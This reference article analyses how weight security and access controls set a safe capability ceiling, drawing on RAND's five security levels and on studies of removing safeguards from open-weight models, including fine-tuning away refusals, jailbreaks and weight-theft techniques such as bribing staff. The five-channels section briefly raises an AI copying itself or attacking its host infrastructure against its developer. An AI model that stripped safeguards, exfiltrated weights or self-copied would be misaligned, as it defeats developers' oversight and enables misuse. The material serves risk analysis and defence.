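# How model weight security and access controls set the level of AI capability that is safe to build

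## Model weights, safeguards and the useful-but-safe range of AI

Model weight security protects a trained AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, from theft. Access controls are the rules and technical limits on who may query, further train or copy a model. Both affect how capable a model a developer can build at acceptable risk, because the harm a model does depends on its abilities, who can use them and under what restrictions. Several AI companies have safety policies that take this relationship into account. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, describes these policies as matching a model's capabilities and risks to a set of safety requirements, including security. RAND also devised a five-level scale for weight protection.

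### What weights are and how a model runs

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, which are layers of small calculating units, loosely inspired by neurons, that pass numbers to units in the next layer. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. According to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an expert survey that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, a training algorithm runs the network on billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights to reduce errors. When training stops, the weights hold what the model has learned. Nobody wrote this knowledge down as rules, and it is difficult to identify which weights hold a given skill.

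Using the finished model is called inference. Software cuts the user's request into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns them into numbers and passes them through the layers, where the weights determine how much each number counts. The result is a score for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. None of this requires the training data or the training code. According to RAND, someone who already has the weights needs only computing power and the model's architecture, which is the plan for how the layers fit together. Trying to keep the architecture secret offers little protection, because it is a small piece of information, many employees have to know it, and an attacker may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights.

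Training a model costs far more than generating text with it. RAND cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent per thousand tokens of output. At those rates, the cost of training GPT-4 would pay for about fifteen trillion tokens. These figures are for 2023 models, and training has become more expensive since. The weights are worth stealing because a thief avoids the cost of training. The thief would still need powerful hardware, since the weights of a frontier model, one at or near the best of its time, take up terabytes. Their size also makes copying them easier to notice.

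### Hosted and open-weight models

With a hosted model, the developer keeps the weights on servers it controls. Users send requests through an app, or from other software through an application programming interface (API), and receive only the answers. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run.

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples to add a skill or change its behaviour. The customer supplies the examples, and the company adjusts the weights on its own machines without releasing them. Among developers who do release weights, Bengio and colleagues distinguish those who release only the weights from those who also release training data and code. Only the second group comes close to "open source" as the term is used in software.

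Publishing weights has advantages. Researchers can examine the model directly, a hospital or law firm can run it without sending private data to anyone, and groups that could never afford to train a leading model can adapt one to a neglected language. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones. But a developer cannot take back weights it has published. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. If the same fault had appeared in gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, OpenAI could have published a corrected file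 but could not have withdrawn the copies already on other people's machines.

### Which safeguards travel with a copied file

Safeguards against harmful use sit in two places, one of which is the model weights. The most common safeguard in the weights is trained refusal. The developer fine-tunes the model on examples and human ratings until it declines harmful requests, such as a request for help with a bomb. The tendency to refuse is then stored in the weights with everything else the model has learned, so every copy of the weights file includes it.

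Other safeguards are separate software and company procedures around the model. The US developer Anthropic used several of these when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Classifiers check traffic for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes these classifiers as smaller AI systems used only for this task. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model answers instead of Fable. Anthropic also keeps a record of all traffic for 30 days so that its staff can spot attacks spread over many requests. Hosted services can also check who their customers are and close the accounts of those who break the rules.

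The classifiers, logs and account checks are not part of the weights, so someone who copies the weights from a server gets the model without them. Releasing filters alongside an open-weight model helps honest users, but as Casper and colleagues point out, anyone running the model can easily switch them off. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reaches the same conclusion.

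Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched on the same day as Fable, shows how much the outer layer matters. It is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive hacking tasks. The testers were not trying to evade the classifiers, so the result applies better to ordinary users than to determined ones. Anthropic has kept this arrangement. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was open to all and Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners.

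The trained refusals do come with a stolen or downloaded copy, but they are cheap to remove. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects experiments showing this, including one in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. Developers have tried to train safeguards that resist such tampering, but the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples could reverse these techniques as well. A likely reason is that fine-tuning changes little of a model's underlying abilities. Jain and colleagues, quoted at the start of *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), describe the safety layer as a thin "wrapper" over intact abilities that a little more training brings back.

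Hosting a model does not entirely prevent users from removing its safeguards by fine-tuning. In another of the experiments collected in MAIAM, Zhan and colleagues did this to a closed model through its own fine-tuning service. But the company running such a service can inspect the training examples, refuse the job or delete the resulting model, which nobody can do when users hold the weights themselves.

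Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start holds up better than other internal safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues did this by filtering the training data. Bengio and colleagues, citing this work, say such filtering is ten times as effective against hostile fine-tuning as defences added after training. But Casper and colleagues note that another team found a filter ineffective on gpt-oss, and that it is unclear whether filtering can work where a harmful skill is entangled with a useful one, as hacking is with cyber defence. They also hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make this laborious. Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everybody, including vaccine researchers. Classifiers and account checks are more selective, but they work only while the developer has sole control of the weights.

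### Too weak to help, too dangerous to have

AI that is kept weak enough to be harmless is little help with the work that would make stronger AI safer. Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) describes a "sweet spot" between AI this weak and AI that is too dangerous to have. Systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve safety research, cyber defence or risk evaluation, but could not disempower humanity given the countermeasures in place.

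Cybersecurity gives the most concrete example of both edges. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5, to selected companies that maintain important software. The model had by then found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, which put it well above the lower edge for cyber defence. Attackers could use the same skill, and Anthropic warned of severe consequences for economies, public safety and national security if it spread to people not committed to using it safely. Anthropic therefore restricted Mythos Preview to a limited group. The public first got a model of that class in June, when Anthropic judged its new safeguards strong enough to release Fable 5.

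The upper edge of the range is the safe capability ceiling, the highest capability at which a developer can build a model and people can use it while expected harm stays within a stated tolerance. Expected harm weighs each bad outcome by its probability, so a small chance of a catastrophe can count for more than a near-certain nuisance. The tolerance has to be stated because no natural point separates safe models from unsafe ones, and two people who agree on every fact about a model may still put the ceiling in different places. The definition covers building as well as use because a model that its developer never releases can still do harm if somebody steals it.

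Carlsmith's earlier essay *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025) describes a similar idea, the "safety range", which is the most powerful AI a given developer can build or deploy safely. Carlsmith compares it with the developer's "capability frontier", the most powerful AI it has built so far. The aim is to keep the frontier within the range. His worry is AI that escapes human control, but he adds that the idea extends in principle to other risks that grow with capability, and misuse by thieves or customers is surely one of these.

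Carlsmith says himself that this picture is a simplification. A model can be superb at finding software flaws and mediocre at chemistry, in which case it makes more sense to think of a separate capability ceiling for each kind of danger. A commenter on *AI for AI safety* argued that safety depends on a great deal besides capability, and that there may be a very big gap between what a company could deploy safely if it did everything right and what it can deploy safely given how companies actually behave. Carlsmith replied that he had deliberately left out such distinctions for simplicity. But the ceiling depends on how companies actually behave, so an excellent security plan does not raise it if staff ignore the plan.

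There may also be no usable range. On one view that Carlsmith takes seriously, any AI strong enough to transform safety work will already be strong enough to overpower us, whatever the countermeasures. Even if the range exists, progress may be so fast that developers pass through it in weeks, or they may spend long enough inside it but fail to get useful work out of their systems. Carlsmith thinks it is unclear whether we will benefit from it, but he argues that its width is partly up to us, since better countermeasures raise its upper limit.

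Weight security and access controls are countermeasures of this kind. They restrict who can use the model's abilities without changing the abilities themselves. They can also reduce the usefulness they are meant to protect. At launch, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to a weaker model, so a researcher working on gene therapy temporarily got less capable help. Anthropic accepted this because it wanted to release the model soon and thought misuse in biology could be catastrophic.

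### Four ways to get at a model's abilities

Abilities pass from a developer to other people by several routes, and each puts different safeguards in the way.

- **Theft** is the copying of weights without permission, whether by an outside hacker or by an employee. The thief can then run the model with no monitoring at all.
- **Authorised access** is use that the developer allows, from a public chatbot to a vetted programme like the one for Mythos 5. The external safeguards stay on unless the developer lifts them, although some users will try to trick their way past.
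- **Fine-tuning** can strip refusals or add skills. It is open to anyone who holds the weights, and to customers of a hosted model where the developer offers the service.
- **Distillation** is the training of one model on the outputs of another, so that ability passes across without the weights. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have built highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples from a leading system, though the method needs an existing "teacher" and cannot by itself push past the best models.

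Test scores alone cannot show whether a model is below a ceiling defined by expected harm, because harm also depends on what people can do with the model. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, as would a stolen copy of either, but what people can do with them differs in all three cases. The same model could therefore be below the ceiling in one setting and above it in another.

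## How the danger of one model depends on who holds it

Suppose a developer has trained a model to refuse harmful requests, and the model knows a lot about virology and is good at finding flaws in software. The examples that follow use the same weights file and vary only who has access to it and what they can do to it.

### One file in four settings

Users of a filtered interface send and receive text, which classifiers check. Someone who wants help with a pathogen has to get past both the classifiers and the model's trained refusals at every step of a long project, while the developer keeps records. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested hosted models for its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) and found that some had hardened defences while others were vulnerable to quick, cheap jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into answering). A terrorist who fails with one model can try another.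 But a developer that notices misuse can stop it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists whose use of Claude could support biological weapons work, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

If the developer switches the classifiers off, only the model's trained refusals can block an answer. Vetted users of Claude Mythos 5 have roughly this access in some areas. The developer can still read the traffic and close an account, so an attacker who finds a jailbreak may not be able to use it for long.

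Customer fine-tuning lets users change the model as well as query it. The developer can inspect their training examples, but Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *TamperBench* that customers can craft examples that pass this screening and still make the model behave harmfully. The altered model still stays on the developer's machines, where classifiers can check its outputs.

None of these protections apply on a thief's servers. A thief can try a request a thousand times with nobody watching, retrain the model, connect it to new tools, give copies away, and keep the file until better methods come along. Theft probably also weakens the protection of the original. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may use open-weight models to look for weaknesses in similar closed ones, and a stolen copy is the closest possible match to the original.

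In their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, the Chinese developer Z.AI and the AI safety social enterprise Concordia AI also argue that risk depends on where a model runs, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. They conclude that a model with public weights crosses a given danger threshold at a lower capability than one available only through an interface. They recommend judging these factors together rather than testing each one separately. Even a crude formula is useful, though, because it shows how far security can reduce the risk and where it stops helping.

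### A simple model of expected harm

The model below is this reference's own illustration and does not come from the literature. Call the model's capability *c*. For each possible holder *i*, let *p* be the probability that the holder gets the model and *h* the harm that the holder could do with it. Both may depend on capability. Then

H(c) = Σ pᵢ(c) × hᵢ(c)

where H is the expected harm, added up over all holders. The safe capability ceiling is the highest *c* at which H stays within the tolerance. "Getting the model" can mean getting the file or only getting access to it, and *h* takes account of whatever safeguards are still on for that holder. For a thief, *h* also has to include the harm done by everybody to whom the thief passes a copy.

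This example considers only theft, with a tolerance of 1 for expected harm and a 5% chance that somebody steals the weights. A model whose theft would cause a harm of 10 is acceptable, because the expected harm is 0.05 × 10, or 0.5. If theft would cause a harm of 100, the expected harm is 5, and the model is acceptable only if the developer reduces the chance of theft to 1%. In general, the largest acceptable harm from theft is the tolerance divided by the chance of theft, which is 20 at a 5% chance and 100 at 1%.

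This overstates how much security helps, because it treats the chance of theft as fixed. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, an agenda by researchers from RAND, the security company Irregular and elsewhere, note that advanced AI systems are becoming more valuable targets, which makes theft more likely. Suppose the chance of theft rises in proportion to the damage it would do, starting from the same 5% for a model whose theft would cause damage of 10. Expected harm then grows with the square of the damage, and the most damage the developer can accept from a theft drops from 20 to about 14. Cutting the chance of theft to a fifth at every level of capability raises that limit to about 32, whereas with a fixed chance of theft it rose from 20 to 100.

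Strict proportionality is an arbitrary assumption, and assuming a weaker relationship would give a smaller effect in the same direction. If a developer trains a better model without improving its security, the model is more likely to be stolen because stronger attackers will now try to steal it.

All these figures are invented. Estimates of either quantity for a real model would be very rough. Two careful analysts could plausibly differ by a factor of ten over the chance of theft, for instance. The formula also leaves out the benefits of having the model.

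### What a holder of the weights can do

The thief's share of expected harm depends on how much of the model's existing ability the thief can unlock and how much they can add. Researchers have tested both on open-weight models, which give an experimenter the same access to the weights that a thief would have.

OpenAI attacked gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but could not have trained such a model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests cut its refusal rate to nearly zero without reducing its general ability. They then trained one version on biology, with access to a web browser,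 and another on hacking puzzles.

The biology results show how much ability a safeguard can hide. The released model scored zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, while the retrained version scored above the human expert baseline. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing refusals and to the browser. The retrained model still fell short of experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. It also did worse than OpenAI's hosted model o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" danger level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in making known biological threats.

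Retraining made much less difference in hacking. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles and saw a gain small enough to be noise. On simulated computer networks, every model they tested scored zero without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so retraining had no refusals to remove. Most of its failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management and stopping too early. This finding is reassuring about gpt-oss but provides little evidence about newer models such as Claude Mythos Preview.

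The study probably understates what the most capable thieves could do. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple tools among its limits, and they did not add the filtered-out biology documents back during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns most of what it knows. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI did not publish the thresholds it used for "High". METR notes that the review left out attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result. This omission matters more for a stolen frontier model than for gpt-oss, because the likely thieves include states.

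Hossain and colleagues tested more models with smaller budgets. They ran nine kinds of attack on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, trying 40 configurations of each attack on each model. They kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, every model scored above 0.74 under its worst attack, including five with special defences. Early trials on two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion weights, gave scores of 0.88 and 0.93.

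The team also rebuilt seven published defences, and none of them withstood full-strength attacks. One existing defended model lowered the worst score by 0.12, but its knowledge score was about 0.18 even before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended version, which makes it a poor choice for anyone who wants a useful model.

### Knowledge the model never had

O'Brien and colleagues removed biology text relevant to weapons from the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. They flagged suspect documents with a keyword list and, in one version, used a classifier to select which of those to drop. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of hostile fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopaedia text did not restore the knowledge either,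 although it quickly undid defences added after training.

The filter did not stop models from using dangerous information supplied to them, and filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. None of the defences tested, alone or in combination, withstood an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied passages. The researchers add that a model may offer little extra help where the dangerous text is easy to look up, because a person could read it without the model.

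Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that the computing for an attack of ten thousand fine-tuning steps costs about $50, provided that the attacker has the data and knows how to fine-tune. Their own experiment used models that learn from protein sequences as a language model learns from text. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at predicting the properties of viral proteins and barely affected their predictions for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences then restored the lost performance for less than $80, even in the largest model. The experiment measured prediction, which falls some way short of the ability to make a weapon.

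O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be an attacker's main obstacle. The dataset they used in their attack and its accompanying tests had cost more than $200,000 to make, and the data was a fairly harmless proxy for hazardous material. Protein sequences are mostly public, so data is hardly an obstacle for protein models. It may be a considerable one for language models, though nobody seems to know how much hazardous data an attacker would need.

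The evidence conflicts on whether larger models regain removed capabilities more easily. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, found that larger models need less hostile fine-tuning to regain them, relative to the compute used to train the models. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share of training data needed for recovery grew with model size on their main test. Neither team tested models with more than 3 billion weights, so it is uncertain how either result applies to frontier models.

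More recent work has made the missing knowledge harder to restore. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also pushed the model away from the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. With a 1-billion-weight model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone to match an unfiltered model. If the same factor applied to O'Brien and colleagues' models, the computing would still cost about $1,000, which might deter a hobbyist but would not deter someone who had stolen weights that cost $100 million to produce.

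### Testing a model that somebody might steal

A developer that might lose its weights therefore needs two sets of test results. Tests with every safeguard on show what customers can do with the model. To learn what a thief could do, the developer has to remove the model's refusals, make a serious attempt to improve it in the dangerous area, and then test it. Z.AI and Concordia AI call this the "upper envelope" of what the weights make possible, and they cite evidence that the gap between the safeguarded and the stripped model widens as models get larger. If so, a developer that tests only the safeguarded version will underestimate the danger of theft by more with each larger model.

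A test that removes a model's refusals exaggerates the danger if it also leaves the model incompetent. When Hossain and colleagues stopped limiting how much ability a model could lose, one model's knowledge score fell from 59% to 18% in the most compliant version, which would be little help with the requests it agreed to.

The developer also has to allow for improvements that do not exist yet. Casper and colleagues note that longer reasoning and fine-tuning on a few examples have lifted models well above their advertised ability. Someone who steals a model's weights can also apply techniques developed after the theft. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accepts that testing should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious party could modify a model, but it is hard to say what range is reasonable for weights that may circulate for years. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus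 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says it is still unclear how to estimate worst-case behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. Until someone works this out, a developer can only add a safety margin. A fairly generous one seems right to me, because many of these tests give only a lower bound on capability.

### Five channels of harm

Theft is only one of the ways in which a model can do harm:

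- A thief takes the weights and runs them without restrictions. Weight security acts on this channel directly.
- An outside user gets harmful help from the hosted model. Refusals, classifiers and account checks limit this, and better protection of the file makes no difference to it.
- An insider misuses access that comes with the job. If the insider copies the weights, that is theft, but an employee can also do damage with an internal version that never leaves the building.
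- The lawful owner, meaning the developer or a government that controls it, uses the model to harm others. It already has the weights, so protection against theft does not restrain it.
- The AI itself acts against its developer's wishes. Gekker and colleagues want researchers to study how AI systems might attack the infrastructure that hosts them. Weight security helps if a model tries to copy itself elsewhere, but not if it does its damage from where it is.

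The expected harm from all five counts against the same tolerance, set here at 1. If the chance of theft is again fixed at 5%, and outside users who get past the safeguards add expected harm equal to 2% of the harm from a theft, the total is 7% of that harm. The developer can then build a model whose theft would cause harm of up to about 14. Cutting the chance of theft to 1% raises this limit to 33. Cutting it further to 0.1%, which is likely to be far harder, raises the limit only to 48, and perfect security would raise it to 50. At that stage, improving the safeguards would help much more, because halving the harm from outside users would raise the limit from 48 to 91.

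Better security therefore substantially raises the level of capability that is safe to build only while theft accounts for most of the tolerable risk. The main source of risk will differ between developers and between dangers. A company with excellent classifiers and poor security has the most to gain from protecting its weights. If a model might seize control of its own servers, even the best protection against theft may do little to reduce the danger.

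### Whether the danger lies in the model alone

Some people would object that a model is either dangerous or it isn't, whoever holds it. Hadley (2026) gives part of the argument in *Guardrails Under Test*, an article in the West Point counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel. A model's capability limits the help it can provide, while its guardrails and disposition determine what it shares. If that limit is low, the objection goes, the holder hardly matters. Nobody was going to break into a well-defended network with gpt-oss. If the limit is high, one should assume that the safeguards will fail, as they often do. In the pilot run of a benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, the organisation Hadley founded, almost a third of answers gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist acts despite the guardrails.

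But the outer limit on harm can be higher than the expected harm. In one form, the same developer's weights scored zero on questions about biological threats, and after some retraining they scored above experts. A customer without access to the weights could not do that retraining. The objection is correct only when theft or publication is certain. A developer that tolerates an expected harm of 1 can then build a model whose theft would cause a harm of 1, whereas at a 5% chance of theft the limit would be 20. Publication is already certain for an open-weight model. Whether a hosted model is close to that case depends on how well its developer can protect the weights from attackers, which no test of the model can measure.

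*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects more narrowly that restricting the distribution of weights blocks only one route and leaves the underlying weakness in place, since fine-tuning can strip safeguards from hosted models too. This is a good argument against careless fine-tuning services, but hosted models are still easier to control because a host can withdraw a customer's altered model on the day it notices a problem.

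### Whether thieves could use what they stole

A thief also needs computing power and skill to use a stolen model. Z.AI and Concordia AI observe that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing and expertise, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. Bengio and colleagues think many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards, but they worry about highly motivated attackers. Wallace and colleagues say that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

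Skill is becoming less of a barrier, however. The US public radio station WYSU (2026) reported in May that removing guardrails used to take time and deep expertise but had become dramatically easier in recent months. One competent team can also remove a model's guardrails and publish the result for ordinary users to download. An audit described in *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) found more than 8,600 open-weight models with altered safety behaviour in public collections, with tens of millions of downloads between them. More than half were in a format for consumer hardware. Most of these models are small enough to run on such hardware, but a frontier model of several terabytes would not be.

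People who can steal a frontier model are also more likely to be able to use it than others who want one. A group that can break into a well-defended AI company already has technical skill, and a state can supply the computers. So the need for these resources mainly protects against people who were unlikely to steal the model anyway. In the worked example, with a 5% chance of theft and a harm of 100, four in five thieves would have to be unable to use the weights to bring expected harm down to the tolerance.

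Computing power limits the scale at which a thief can use a stolen model. Running thousands of copies for a long hacking campaign takes a lot of hardware, and somebody may notice it or cut off the supply. Getting one set of instructions for a pathogen takes very little hardware, though the thief would then need a laboratory and skilled staff. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues for describing potential attackers in finer detail, which seems the right approach for assumptions about thieves' hardware. A developer that relies on thieves lacking hardware should specify which thieves and which kind of harm it has in mind.

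## What the five security levels mean

To estimate the probability of theft, a developer has to know who might try to steal the weights and what those people could do. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) divides attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5), one for each class. A system at SL3, for instance, should stop OC3 attackers and all weaker ones. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security, and looked for real cases to support what the experts said.

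### Five classes of attacker

RAND defines each class by the largest operation that belongs in it.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access |
| OC2: opportunistic professionals | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking tools, no access |
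| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Several months | $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure, or an insider's access |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber powers | 100 people from several professions | One year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the strongest states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

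The classes describe operations, so one organisation can run operations in several classes. A capable hacker group's operation counts as OC2 when the group opportunistically attacks many victims, and as OC3 when it spends months on one. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a few OC5 operations.

The budget covers a single operation and leaves out what the attacker has already spent on tools, so RAND warns against measuring security by the price of a break-in. A working attack on the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but a state that already has one can reuse it for very little.

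Insiders are hard to place on the scale. A disgruntled researcher may have no money or hacking skill, but does have a staff pass and a login. RAND grouped insiders with crime syndicates because defending against either takes about the same investment, although the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

### Thirty-eight routes to the weights

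RAND lists 38 techniques, or attack vectors, in nine families. Four of the families are ordinary hacking. Attackers can run their own code on a company's machines by exploiting software flaws, steal or guess login details, break the access control system, or bypass it, perhaps by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server.

A fifth family is specific to AI and includes flaws in machine-learning software and attempts to reconstruct a model from its answers. RAND also puts distillation here because its study covers mimicking a model as well as copying its weights.

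The remaining families cover much of traditional espionage. Spies can tap communications, pick up signals that leak from equipment, or get into a network that has no outside connection. They can enter the building by stealth or force, or tamper with something the company buys. They can also bribe or threaten its employees, pressure them through an investor, or train people to apply for jobs there.

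RAND included a technique if it found evidence of real use, if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work, or if several experts testified to cases that are not public. Some published cases are mundane. The breach of the password company LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, which had gone unpatched even though a fix had been available for more than two years. Intruders reached the retailer Target through its heating and air-conditioning system and exposed the financial details of 110 million customers. At the other extreme, American and German intelligence secretly bought a Swiss maker of cipher machines, which gave them access to the secrets of dozens of countries for decades.

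Strong defenses against one family of attacks do not make up for weak defenses against another. For example, a company that encrypts everything can still lose its weights if an attacker bribes an engineer.

### How the estimates rise with the attacker

RAND asked the experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each technique. It showed them draft scores, collected objections, and held workshops where they could argue in person. Most experts commented on only a minority of the techniques. The final scores roughly represent the middle of the experts' opinions, though RAND rejected any claim that a technique was infeasible for attackers already known to have used it.

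A score of 1 means a chance of success of up to 20%, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so that 5 means more than 80%. These are some of the results:

| Technique | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Using a known flaw that the victim has not fixed | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
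| Having a large stock of such unknown flaws | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing or persuading an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Placing an agent as a job candidate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

Of the 38 techniques, none scores 4 or 5 for amateurs, two do for OC2, 13 for OC3, 18 for OC4 and 29 for OC5. Nine techniques score 1 for everyone below OC4 and higher for states, although RAND's text says eight. A company that has only worried about criminals may have no defence against these nine.

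Each score estimates how likely one operation is to succeed against a victim with only the basic defences of SL1. An attack counts as a success if it brings the attacker closer to the weights, even if many steps remain, so the scores are not the chances of losing the weights. If ten groups each have a 10% chance of success with a technique, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 65%.

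### From scores to security measures

For each level, RAND describes a benchmark, the minimum set of measures that it estimates would stop the matching attackers. RAND first assigned each defence against a technique to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that technique, meaning they have more than about a 20% chance of succeeding with it. It then adjusted the lists over several rounds with the experts. Each benchmark includes the measures from the levels below it, and the benchmarks cover weights during training, research, internal use, public use and use on a customer's premises.

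SL1 and SL2 are mostly ordinary good security practice. At SL1, a company logs access to the weights and requires proof of identity beyond a password. At SL2, it keeps weights on servers and never on laptops, blocks or regularly searches for copies that break its storage rules, and pays outsiders to try to break in.

#### SL3: criminals and insiders

SL3 should stop well-known criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disloyal employees. The company keeps the weights in a few centrally managed places, and researchers cannot make extra copies. Staff can work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, in a sealed room with no outside connection, or on a server that lets out very little data.

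RAND suggests limiting access to the output-limited servers to 100 people, access to the sealed network to 50, and the ability to make copies to 20. At least two people must approve any change to sensitive code. The AI company also screens staff with access every six months, and gives its hired attackers employee logins so they can test what an insider could do.

The limit on outgoing data works because frontier models are large. In one of RAND's examples, each of up to 50 accounts may take out one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need 83 years to remove a one-terabyte model, while an attacker who controlled all 50 accounts would need 20 months. But a thief may not need the whole file, because less precise copies of the weights often work well enough and part of a model may be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful content is at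 least ten times smaller than the file, which cuts the 20 months to two. If much smaller models become dangerous, this defence may stop working.

#### SL4: most state operations

SL4 should stop most standard operations by leading intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups. At this level the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. It stores weights on physically separate systems and routes every outside connection through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. Hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, limits the flow of data on all connections, rather than only some as at SL3.

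RAND's example limits total outflow to 5% of the weights' size per year. For a one-terabyte model, that allows 50 gigabytes a year, or about 500 characters of plain text for each of 100 million users. A popular service would need many separate installations or a looser limit. RAND says more research is needed to set the figure, and its experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work and whether they would hurt ordinary users.

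They agreed much more about confidential computing, in which the chip keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside a protected area that runs only approved code. In 2024 this technology was still immature on AI chips and did not protect against physical attack. Other SL4 measures include a ban on phones near the machines, a delay of at least 24 hours before changes to the code that handles weights, and vetting of investors.

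#### SL5: the top priorities of the strongest states

SL5 is meant to defend against the handful of operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities. Except for copies in production use, the weights stay on a network with no outside connection. Everyone who enters is supervised. Hardware and software come from inside the company or from an extremely reliable supplier, and the company accepts that a broken service may stay down if repairing it would mean connecting an outside device. Isolation alone is not enough, because OC5 attackers score 4 for getting into isolated networks.

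RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Some of the necessary equipment did not exist.

The number of independent security layers rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5. A layer counts as independent only if it should hold when all the others have failed. RAND treats the failure of any one layer in testing as a failure of the whole system. The higher levels have more layers because a state may have a stock of flaws that defenders don't know about, and could get through several defences at once.

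### How much confidence a level deserves

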